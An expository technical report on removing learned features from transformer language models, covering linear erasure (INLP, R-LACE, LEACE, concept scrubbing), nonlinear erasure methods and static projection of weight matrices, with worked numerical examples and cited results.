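# Removing a Learned Feature from a Transformer: Methods and Verification

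## What a feature is and what removing it can mean

Feature removal means editing a trained neural network so that one thing it has learned stops influencing its output. This report covers transformers, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that could come next. As it learns to do this well, it comes to represent things like the gender of a noun, the mood of a film review, and facts about dangerous pathogens. A company may remove a feature so that a classifier ignores gender, a developer may want to remove hazardous knowledge before releasing a model, and a researcher may remove a property to see how the model behaves without it.

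Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output) that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use the word more loosely, for any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside the model. The looser definition suits this subject better, because the strict one excludes anything with no effect on behaviour, and researchers often disagree about whether a model uses what it represents.

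### The residual stream

At each token position a transformer keeps one vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a list of numbers from a lookup table. Each layer then contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both compute something from the current vector and add the result back in. So at any depth

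h = embedding + everything the attention modules have added so far + everything the MLPs have added so far.

The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

A module reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix. Attention has three of these reading matrices (query W_Q, key W_K and value W_V), and a standard MLP has one, W_1. Each module also has a writer matrix that produces what it adds to the stream: the output projection W_O for attention and the down projection W_2 for the MLP. Much of the editing in the literature is done on these writer matrices. The embedding table also writes to the stream, once, at the start. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream into token scores. Each token's score is the dot product of the final vector with that token's row of W_U.

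Because each module adds its output to the residual stream, information stays there unless a later module writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged basis, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. We therefore have no reason to expect a feature to sit in a single coordinate.

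This picture leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each module processes it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that step into the neighbouring matrices, but the scale factor still depends on the input. If an edit shortens the vector, normalisation will therefore slightly enlarge the components that the edit left unchanged.

### Finding a feature's direction

Most removal methods assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, a unit vector u in the stream, and that the dot product h·u measures how strongly the feature is present. This is the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form is that all features work this way, and the weak form is that some do. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to the strong form: language models represent days of the week on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral.

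How a feature is defined can also determine whether a linear probe finds it. In one experiment on a model trained to play the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 99% when distinguishing the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's.

There are three common ways to find u.

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is the difference of means, which is the average activation over texts that express the concept minus the average over matched texts that do not, scaled to length 1. The quality of the pairs matters a good deal. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, used about 250 pairs for each of 17 concepts, and human raters then checked a sample. For "moral valence", none of the ten sampled pairs passed cleanly, because the negative examples were morally bad rather than morally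 neutral. The resulting direction separates the two groups well, but it measures good against bad, so removing it would not be the same as removing moral content as such.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the feature from activations. If it is linear, its weight vector gives the feature's direction. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Barez and colleagues stress that it does not show that later layers use the information, which may be left over from earlier processing.

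Difference of means and probes both need labelled examples, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, with a penalty for using many at once. Researchers then name each entry by inspecting the texts on which it is active, but the names can be misleading. Barez and colleagues describe an entry for "starts with S" that is not active on the word "short", because a more specific entry for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. They consider supervised tools such as probes more direct for a concept chosen in advance.

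Whichever method supplies it, a direction is specific to the layer where it was measured, so an editor who finds one direction at one layer has usually not found the whole feature. Henry compared the directions of the 17 concepts in 29 models at the start and end of the stretch of layers where each concept takes shape. The mean cosine between the two was 0.285, where 1 would mean no rotation. Two independent estimates of the same direction at the same layer had a cosine of 0.970, so estimation error explains little of the gap, although Henry took that baseline where the signal is strongest and it probably understates the error. Each concept also had an average of 2.21 such stretches per model.

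### Projection, while the model runs or in the weights

Given u, the standard way to take the feature out of a vector is to project it out:

h′ = h − (h·u)u.

If u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 5), their dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the feature has strength 2. Subtracting 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from h gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6, 5), and h′·u = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The subtraction doesn't change the part of h at right angles to u.

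But other features need not be orthogonal to u. If a second feature lies along (1, 0, 0), projecting out u lowers its reading from 2 to 0.8. Barez and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that models represent many more features than the stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. If that is right, the directions can be nearly orthogonal at best, and projecting one out always changes the readings of the others a little. The overlaps in a real model would mostly be far smaller than in this example.

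One way to project is to add a step that changes h at chosen layers while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) classes such interventions as external filters rather than removal of learned information. Anyone who has the weights can leave the step out. The alternative is to change the weights once and save the result, so that the edit is part of the saved model.

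Projecting the residual stream at run time and editing a module's weights are not interchangeable, even when they use the same u. Suppose the stream already carries 2 units along u and a module adds 3 more. Projecting the stream after that module leaves 0. Editing the module's writer matrix so it can't write along u leaves the original 2. Matching the run-time result would also require editing every earlier writer matrix, including the embedding.

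The effect of a weight edit on the edited module's own output can be calculated exactly. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) gives the identity for an attention head that writes W·a(x), where a(x) is the head's internal activation on input x. Projecting a unit direction u out of a(x) before W acts removes exactly (Wu)(u·a(x)) from the head's contribution to the stream. Projecting a stream direction out of W's output instead removes exactly the part of W·a(x) along that direction. Either edit can also change the outputs of later modules, because they read the altered stream.

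### The Jacobian

Working out what later modules do with a change requires the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives that says how a small change at one point in the model changes a later point. Suppose the stream has two entries and some later stage computes

z1 = h1 + h2²
z2 = 3h2.

At h = (1, 2), this gives z = (5, 6), and the Jacobian has first row (1, 4) and second row (0, 3). The 4 is the derivative of h2² at h2 = 2, so a small increase in h2 raises z1 by about four times as much. Raising h2 by 0.01 should change z by (0.04, 0.03). The true change is (0.0401, 0.03). The prediction is very close because the step is small, and it gets worse as the step grows.

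The Jacobian also depends on the point where it is evaluated. At h2 = 0, the entry that was 4 becomes 0, so a small change in h2 has no first-order effect on z1. A Jacobian computed on one prompt can therefore be inaccurate for another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* addresses this by taking the Jacobian from a given layer to the final layer and averaging it over token positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying the average by W_U gives the typical first-order effect of a change at that layer on every token score.

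### Three goals that go by the name of removal

Someone who reports that a feature is gone may mean that no classifier can find it in the activations, that the outputs no longer depend on it, or that nobody can easily bring it back. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

Removing a feature can mean making it unreadable from the activations. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on linear erasure, says the activations guard a feature if no classifier in a chosen family predicts it better than a constant guess that ignores the activations. Whether a feature is guarded therefore depends on the family. Suppose a coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability when the feature is present, and 0 when it is absent. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier gains nothing from that coordinate, but a classifier that squares it first is always right. *LEACE* accordingly says that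 a model cannot use a guarded feature provided the classifiers are expressive enough relative to the model. Transformers are not linear, so guarding a feature against linear classifiers does not guarantee that a transformer cannot use it.

Removing a feature can mean removing its effect on the model's outputs. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property it encodes by removing the property from the representation, running the rest of the model on the altered version, and measuring how its behaviour changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists the checks needed to show that the model uses the property. The property has to be present to begin with, removing it has to hurt performance more than removing the same amount of random information does, and restoring it should bring performance close to the original level.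 If removal changes nothing, the model may never have used the property, or it may have a second copy that the edit missed.

Removing a feature can also mean making it hard to bring back. A model can pass every behavioural test and still regain the feature after a little retraining. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) measures this with a recovery rate, which is the edited model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. With the methods tested, the rate was above 88% for information learned in pretraining, and the paper concludes that most of the information was hidden rather than removed. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) added an edit of the token embeddings to existing erasure methods. This improved erasure of the target only moderately, but it reduced the accuracy that retraining regained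 by up to 33%.

Surveys of unlearning, a neighbouring field that tries to make models forget training data, make similar distinctions but define the categories differently. *SoK* (2025) sorts methods by whether they are meant to eliminate the knowledge or only to restrict the output while the knowledge remains. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a scale from suppressed behaviour through weakened representations to true forgetting, where the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the data. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for true forgetting in this sense.

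Comparison with a model retrained without the target data is a clear standard when the target is a list of documents. It is much less clear for a feature such as grammatical gender, because no particular set of documents taught it to the model, so there is no obvious retrained model to compare with. Even what the target includes can be a matter of choice. Yoon and colleagues ask whether forgetting Stephen King means forgetting his biography, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations.

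The main approaches to editing a transformer define removal by different goals. Linear erasure aims to make the feature unreadable. Static projection, which edits the writer matrices, and Jacobian-based edits aim to change the model's outputs. Methods that delete features found inside the weights, often with a sparse autoencoder, share that aim, but their proponents also hope the result will be harder to undo. Critics who say that editing weights after training only suppresses a feature judge all of these methods by whether the feature comes back. These groups disagree partly about facts and partly about which goal should count as removal.

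### A toy model

A model small enough to work through by hand makes the differences easier to see. Its stream has width 3 and starts at (0, 0, 0). The input determines two numbers: a, the strength of an unwanted feature, and b, a signal worth keeping. Module A writes a along (1, 0, 0) and b along (0, 1, 0). Module B comes later. It obtains a from the input on its own, without reading what A wrote, and writes a second copy along (0, 0, 1). (In a real transformer B would have to work a out from the stream as well, for instance from traces in the token embeddings. The toy model gives it a separate line to the input to keep the stream down to three numbers.)

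The final stream is h = (a, b, a), and the model produces a single output score:

2h1 + h2 + h3 = 2a + b + a = 3a + b.

Two thirds of the unwanted feature's influence on the score comes through A's copy and one third through B's. The example includes a second copy because real models seem to have redundant copies too. Barez and colleagues note that transformers can represent the same information redundantly across many components. With a = 2 and b = 5, the stream ends at (2, 5, 2) and the score is 11. An edit that removes only the feature's effect on the score has to turn 3a + b into b for every input, which in this case lowers the score from 11 to 5.

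## Linear erasure: making the feature unreadable

Linear erasure changes activations so that no linear classifier can predict the feature better than a constant guess. The argument for treating this as removal is that every matrix that reads the residual stream takes dot products with it after normalisation has rescaled it. If no linear function of the rescaled vector separates texts with the feature from texts without it, none of those dot products does either. An editor can check the criterion from means and covariances. It covers every linear classifier, including those nobody has trained, whereas a behavioural test covers only the prompts someone tried.

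The argument is weakest at the next step, because an MLP applies a nonlinear function to its dot products. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to handle this nonlinearity, but they build on three linear methods.

### Projecting until the classifiers fail

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the activations.
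2. Project the classifier's weight vector out of every activation, so that its score no longer varies with the input.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and repeat, until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the commonest label.

One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the feature. Ravfogel and colleagues tried the method on GloVe, a table of fixed word vectors that predates transformers, using 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. At first, a linear classifier separated the male-biased words from the female-biased ones perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. A small MLP trained on the same projected vectors still reached 85.0%.

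They also warned that the result holds only on average over a dataset. Even if no linear classifier can predict gender across a full set of biographies, one trained only on the nurses' biographies may still be able to.

INLP also tends to delete more than necessary, as an example in the appendix of *LEACE* shows. Suppose an activation has two entries, x and x + z, where x and the feature z are independent and each is +1 or −1 at random. The best linear predictor of z is the second entry minus the first, which equals z exactly. INLP therefore projects out the direction (−1, 1), leaving x + z/2 in both entries. This still varies with z, so INLP runs a second round, which leaves (0, 0) and destroys x as well. Projecting out (0, 1) instead would have removed z and kept x, leaving (x, 0).

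So the direction that best predicts a feature is in general the wrong one to delete.

### Erasure as a game

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) frames the search for the right direction as a game. One player chooses a linear classifier to minimize the prediction error, while the other chooses a projection that removes at most k dimensions to maximize it. The paper solves the game exactly for linear regression, where the projection should remove the direction of the covariance between the activations and the label, which is (0, 1) in the example above.

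They found no such formula for classification. Searching for the projection with gradient methods is hard because the average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection matrix. Their algorithm, R-LACE, enlarges the set of allowed matrices to include all such averages. It then alternates between gradient steps for the classifier and the matrix, moving the matrix back into the enlarged set each time. In practice, the final matrix was close to a proper projection.

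Their main test used BERT, a 2018 transformer that predicts hidden words, and Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. They aimed to erase gender and keep profession.

| Edit to BERT's activations | Gender accuracy (linear classifier) | Profession accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.32% | 79.14% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 98.98% | 79.09% |
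| INLP, 100 directions | 53.21% | 71.94% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.48% | 78.86% |
| Always guessing the commonest label | 53.52% | 30.0% |

Removing a single well-chosen direction worked as well as removing about a hundred with INLP. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reached a similar result on word vectors with a simpler method. Projecting out the difference between the two groups' means once hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other words' neighbours less. Neither result extends to nonlinear classifiers. On GloVe vectors after R-LACE, an MLP with one hidden layer still predicted gender with over 90% accuracy.

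### The covariance theorem

Why one direction is enough became clear in 2023, when Belrose and colleagues, in *LEACE*, proved that three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function (the usual training losses are convex).
- The average activation is the same for every value of the feature.
- Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the feature's label.

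For the proof, first suppose the groups have equal means. A linear predictor's average output is then the same for every group. With a convex loss, a group's average loss is never lower than the loss at its average output. Replacing every output with the shared average therefore can't raise the loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as the predictor. Now suppose the means differ. Adding a small weight along the difference to a constant guess lowers the cross-entropy loss, so the constant guess was not the best. The third condition follows from the second because, for a yes-or-no feature, the covariance of an entry with the label equals the probability of "yes" times the gap between the entry's mean in the "yes" group and its overall mean.

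It follows that an affine map, r(h) = Ph + b, erases the feature exactly when P sends the covariance with the label to zero. Many maps do this. Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance, and called it LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure. Write μ for the mean activation, Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations, s for their covariance with the label, and M for the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2). Then

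r(h) = h − M⁻¹ Q M (h − μ),

where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the direction Ms. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

Whitening rescales and rotates the activations so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. In those coordinates, only one direction covaries with the label. The smallest edit that removes this covariance is therefore an orthogonal projection, which drops that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Undoing the whitening then restores the original scale and correlations. The proof uses the same idea. Each entry of h is a weighted sum of uncorrelated whitened coordinates, and the best permitted approximation keeps every term except the one that covaries with the label.

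For a single yes-or-no feature the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − s · [sᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [sᵀΣ⁻¹s].

LEACE thus measures the feature along Σ⁻¹s, the direction of the best linear predictor, and subtracts along s, the direction of the difference in means. A projection that measures along one direction and subtracts along another is oblique. It becomes orthogonal only when the two coincide. On the two-entry example the methods compare like this:

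| Method | Measures along | Subtracts along | Result | Mean squared change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INLP, two rounds | (−1, 1), then (1, 1) | the same | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Best orthogonal projection | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (x, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (x, x) | 1 |

LEACE changes the second entry from x + z to x, the same edit that someone who knew how the data was generated would make by hand.

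Linear erasure has to delete the direction completely, because a new classifier can compensate for shrinking. If an edit leaves 1% of a component, the classifier can multiply its weight on that component by 100. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) makes this point about a family of soft filters. These filters are invertible, so a classifier free to adjust its weights can reproduce every linear score that was available before filtering.

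### What the guarantee leaves out

"Better than a constant guess" here means lower convex loss, and a linear classifier can still beat a constant guess on accuracy. Suppose a coordinate takes the values −1, −1 and 2 equally often when the feature is present, and 1, 1 and −2 when it is absent. Both means are 0, so the theorem applies, and logistic regression on this coordinate does no better than a constant guess. Yet the rule "present if negative" is right two times out of three. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes a similar gap for scores that measure how well a classifier ranks pairs of examples.

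The theorem also applies to a particular distribution of inputs, and the editor has only a sample from it. This seems to matter little in practice if new inputs are of the same kind. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a linear probe for a galaxy's spatial extent explained 90.3% of the variance before LEACE and essentially none afterwards, on galaxies not used to fit the map.

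A more serious problem is that erasing a feature over the whole dataset can leave it readable within subgroups. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of the biographies, profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased activations. This is consistent with the theorem, because erasure equalises the average activations for men and women overall, while the averages can still differ among nurses or among surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes guarding over the whole dataset from guarding within each group of the task.

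### The toy model

The toy model's final state is (a, b, a), where a is the unwanted feature and b the signal to keep. Let both have mean zero and no correlation, and write v for the variance of a. The label here is a itself, since LEACE also works for a continuous feature if the loss is squared error. The covariance of the state with a is

s = (v, 0, v).

The first and third entries always move together, and the second is uncorrelated with them, so s already lies along one of the natural axes of the data and the projection is orthogonal. The unit direction is u = (1, 0, 1)/√2, and the state's component along it is (a + a)/√2 = √2·a. Subtracting √2·a·u = (a, 0, a) gives

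r(a, b, a) = (0, b, 0).

The score 3a + b becomes b, so for a = 2 and b = 5 it drops from 11 to 5, as required. Erasing one direction removes both copies of a because the covariance reflects every place where a appears.

If a and b were correlated, erasing a would also remove the part of the wanted signal, b, that a linear classifier could use to guess a. Suppose b tends to rise by 0.5 for each unit of a. The covariance then has a nonzero middle entry too, so LEACE subtracts (a, 0.5a, a). The state (2, 5, 2) becomes (0, 4, 0), and the score becomes 4.

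The timing of the erasure also matters. If the editor applies LEACE between the two modules, LEACE turns (a, b, 0) into (0, b, 0), but module B then writes its copy, so the state ends as (0, b, a) and the score is 7.

### Scrubbing every layer

Belrose and colleagues dealt with this by applying LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so maps fitted to the unedited model would no longer match those activations. Concept scrubbing therefore fits the map for the first layer, runs the erased activations through that layer, fits the second map to the output, and so on through the last layer.

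They tested it by scrubbing part-of-speech information from seven LLaMA and Pythia language models, then measuring their text-prediction loss in bits per byte (lower is better). For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, whereas deleting a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. An orthogonal projection that erases the feature equally well raised it to 3.24. A researcher who used only the orthogonal method would greatly overestimate how much the model depends on part of speech.

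The 1.73 figure is less certain. Three of the four Pythia models did worse after scrubbing than a baseline that uses only token frequencies (3.57 against 2.66 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model). Losing part of speech alone shouldn't make a model worse than that, so the edits probably did other damage too. Oblique projections can also lengthen vectors, and in early runs the activations at some layers grew without limit. Blending the LEACE map with the orthogonal one until the total variance returned to its original level fixed this. Because both maps erase the feature, any blend of them does too.

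Belrose and colleagues asked for tests on features narrower than part of speech. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a small one, in which erasing negation at layer 6 of BERT lowered accuracy on a behavioural test from 59% to 45.7%. Across all features and tasks, 8 of 11 checks confirmed that the damage was specific to the erased feature.

Concept scrubbing normally runs as an extra step in the forward pass, but an editor can sometimes build it into the weights. Suppose the map acts just after normalisation, where Belrose and colleagues placed it. The query matrix then computes

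W_Q(Ph + b) = (W_Q P)h + W_Q b.

Replacing W_Q by W_Q P and adding W_Q b to the bias gives exactly the same result with no extra step. The editor has to do this for every matrix that reads the vector, and has to add a bias where the architecture lacks one. The replacement works because nothing nonlinear lies between the map and the matrix. It fails if the map comes before normalisation, because the scale factor depends on the input. The edit leaves the feature in the residual stream, where any matrix the editor missed, including the unembedding, can still read it. Moving the erasure into the writer matrices, as static projection does, would require one projection that suits every later layer.

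### Nonlinear classifiers

A transformer's own MLPs might recover an erased feature, as the MLPs that recovered gender after INLP and R-LACE did. Two hidden units are enough to detect the ±1-or-0 feature from the earlier example, which LEACE leaves unchanged because the means are already equal. If h·u is the coordinate that carries the feature, then ReLU(h·u) + ReLU(−h·u) is 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Even without an MLP, a softmax classifier with more than two classes, trained on linearly erased activations, can make predictions that reveal the erased feature completely, according to *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022).

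In reply, Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no one can protect a feature from every nonlinear classifier without severely damaging the activations, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could hold the feature in encrypted form, and a classifier would have to break the encryption to find it. On this view, linear erasure offers the strongest guarantee available. Others have tried three different ways to do better in practice.

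Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduce LEOPARD, which tries to match the two groups' whole activation distributions, whereas LEACE matches only their means. It searches for an orthogonal projection that minimizes a distance between the distributions, which is zero only if they are identical. LEOPARD works better when LEACE is applied first. On the BERT biographies, keeping 150 dimensions reduced an MLP's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, with chance at 53.5%. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. On tweets labelled by dialect, as a proxy for race, the probe still reached 57.2% with only 15 dimensions left, against a chance level of 50%.

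In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) assume that real activations occupy a thin, curved region of activation space, and that edits which leave this region damage other features. Their method trains an MLP to predict the feature, then finds the small change to each activation that would most reduce the MLP's confidence. It keeps only the part of that change that lies along the directions in which the nearest unedited activations vary. It takes a short step, repeats the process, and retrains the MLP every eight rounds. The full version first applies LEACE and a correction for unequal variances.

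The tests of MANCE covered sycophancy, gender and safety in 13 language models, and 40 facial attributes in an image model. Leakage is the difference in accuracy between a newly trained MLP and always guessing the most common label. When accuracy on a control feature such as profession was allowed to drop by at most one point, LEACE alone left 19.1 points of leakage on the language models, and adding MANCE cut this to 1.5. With a three-point allowance, the full version averaged 0.0 over the 37 of 39 cases in which it stayed within the allowance. A variant that took steps of similar size without the restriction to natural directions left 9.8 points, which is good evidence that the restriction matters. For sycophancy, linear erasure alone was enough.

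There are reasons to discount these figures a little. The eraser trains against MLPs, and the test uses another MLP, with 128 hidden units and 200 training steps. Avitan and colleagues also appear to choose each run's best step using the same test data they use to report leakage. They describe the results as measurements under one probe protocol, not a guarantee.

The third approach does come with a theorem. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder that turns each activation into a code, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from the code and the feature's true value. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the code and the feature. Because the decoder is given the feature's value, the code needs to hold only the other information in the activation. The theorem is that if reconstruction is perfect and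 the code is fully independent of the feature, no classifier of any kind can recover the feature from the code, and the code keeps all the other information.

Training may not reach either condition, and the theorem also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the feature, which is false for gender and profession. Even so, this method has the best results on the BERT biographies of the three that guard against nonlinear probes, with about 74% profession accuracy and about 56% gender accuracy. At the same gender accuracy, the kernel-based eraser from *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) kept profession accuracy at 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels. Some loss of profession accuracy is unavoidable because some professions are mostly male or mostly female, so an activation that revealed profession perfectly would also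 reveal gender better than chance.

Low leakage is only part of what matters when editing a transformer, though. The erasure results all come from probes on extracted activations, and none of the erasure experiments measures how an erased activation affects the rest of the language model. LEOPARD's projection could be built into the weights, but it deletes most of BERT's 768 dimensions. MANCE needs a search for neighbours at every activation. The autoencoder's code isn't a stream vector, so later layers can't use it. Its decoder can produce a stream vector with the feature set to a chosen value, and Simai and colleagues used this to move the final-layer states of Qwen2.5-7B from "toxic" to "non-toxic". Average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074, with some loss of fluency. This method replaces the feature's value instead of erasing it, but replacement may often be what an editor wants.

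### Readable but unused

Linear erasure can also delete information the model never used. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al.) was the first paper to test this directly. It used INLP to erase six grammatical properties, one at a time, from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, it deleted as many random directions as INLP had removed.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before (commonest label) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after | After random deletion |
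| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.34% (31.76%) | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Named entities | 93.53% (86.09%) | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% (59.25%) | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| Syntactic dependency | 76.00% (11.44%) | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |

A probe could easily find the start of a phrase, yet erasing this feature did not lower word accuracy, which was about 94% before any edit. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that erasure caused. When the model had to predict a hidden word, the task it was trained on, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random deletion. The feature is therefore better described as barely used at this layer than as unused.

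We can infer very little about syntax from the last row of the table, because INLP had deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions and deleting that many at random was nearly as destructive. Barez and colleagues point out that, in general, flaws in the erasure method confound any conclusion about what the model uses.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment layer by layer with LEACE. It lowered the rank of the activations by 17, whereas 20 rounds of INLP had lowered it by 360. Erasure with INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11, although linear probes predicted part of speech best in earlier layers.

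## Static projection: stopping the weights from writing a direction

Static projection changes the writer matrices once so that no module can add anything to the residual stream along a chosen unit direction r. Unlike concept scrubbing, which adds a step at every layer, it adds no steps to the model. The technique became widely known through work by Arditi and colleagues in 2024 on how chat models refuse requests.

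### The edit

A module computes an internal activation a and writes Wa to the stream, where W is its writer matrix. Projecting r out of that output gives

(I − rrᵀ)(Wa) = [(I − rrᵀ)W]a.

Here I is the identity matrix, and multiplying a vector by rrᵀ keeps only its part along r. The right-hand side shows that the editor can apply the projection to W in advance, whatever a turns out to be. The edited matrix is

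W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W = W − r(rᵀW).

The entries of rᵀW give the component of each column of W along r, and the edit subtracts that component from the column. Take r = (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix with columns (1, 3) and (2, 0). Their components along r are 3 and 1.2, so the columns become (−0.8, 0.6) and (1.28, −0.96). Both are now at right angles to r, and so is any linear combination of them. If the module also adds a bias b, the edit replaces it with (I − rrᵀ)b.

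To remove a subspace, the editor collects k orthonormal directions that span it as the columns of a matrix R and replaces W with W′ = (I − RRᵀ)W. Directions measured from data are rarely orthogonal, so the editor first has to replace them with orthonormal ones that span the same subspace. Removing the measured directions one after another can bring back a component that was already removed. For example, projecting (1, 0) out of (5, 5) leaves (0, 5), and projecting (0.6, 0.8) out of that leaves (−2.4, 1.8), which has a component along (1, 0) again.

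### Why nothing along r appears at any layer

If the editor projects r out of the embedding table, every writer matrix, and every bias that reaches the stream, the stream has no component along r at any layer, for any input. This follows by induction over the modules.

At the start the stream is an edited embedding, so h·r = 0. Now suppose h·r = 0 just before some module. The module adds W′a + b′, and

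r·(h + W′a + b′) = r·h + r·(W′a) + r·b′ = 0 + 0 + 0.

The component is still zero after this module, and so after every later one. This holds for any a. Attention, the MLP's activation function and the normalisation before each module can all be nonlinear, because their results reach the stream only through W′.

The weight edit is equivalent to projection at run time, provided the run-time version projects r out of the embedding and again after every module. Both models start from the same vector. If their streams agree before a module, the module computes the same a in both. The run-time version then projects r out of h + Wa + b. Since h already has no component along r, the result is h + W′a + b′, the same as with the edited weights. The streams therefore agree after every module, and the two models give the same token scores on every input, apart from rounding.

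Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, used this construction for a direction that has no effect on the model. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries before rescaling it, so a component along (1, 1, …, 1) never affects any module. They removed this direction from the starting vector and from each module's output weights and biases. Their formula for the weights is the projection above with r = (1, …, 1)/√d, where d is the width of the stream. They also show that the stream keeps an average of zero if and only if the starting vector and every module's output have an average of zero. The edited model computes exactly the same function, but it can use RMSNorm, which only rescales, and this reduces running time by 1–10%. Removing a feature that modules do use also changes their activations, and therefore the outputs.

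### Where the proof breaks

The proof needs a complete list of everything that adds to the stream. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) extends the zero-average construction to arbitrary networks by tracing each vector back to the operations that produced it. A matrix's output is safe if the editor projects the matrix, a sum is safe if all its parts are, and a safe vector stays safe when multiplied by a single number. Most other operations, such as ReLU or softmax, break the guarantee unless the editor inserts an explicit projection after them. The same rules hold for any direction r.

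If the editor projects the writers but not the embedding table, the component along r at each position keeps its initial value through the last layer, because no module can add to it or cancel it. The final stream may therefore have a larger component along r than it had in the original model.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* gives some idea of how much embeddings matter in practice. Across 18 topics, projecting directions out of the MLP weights of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 84.4% to 43.8%, where chance is 25%. Also editing the embeddings of a few dozen relevant tokens lowered it further, to 29.1%. On Gemma-2-2B, the embedding edit lowered accuracy from 43.7% to 37.7%. This isn't a clean test of the proof, because the attention matrices weren't edited and the embedding edit subtracted different directions.

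Some models, including Gemma 2, use the same table for embedding and unembedding, so editing it also changes how the model scores tokens. The scores change because the last normalisation multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, which can create a component along r just before the unembedding, even though the final stream has none. Keeping a separate, unedited table for the unembedding avoids this change, though anyone with the weights could then copy the intact table back into the embedding.

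**Biases and position vectors.** An unedited bias adds the same amount along r for every input, which violates the guarantee but carries no information about the input. BERT adds a position vector to the embedding at each position, so the editor has to project those vectors too. GPT-J handles position inside its attention modules, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) notes that GPT-J's position encodings never enter the residual stream.

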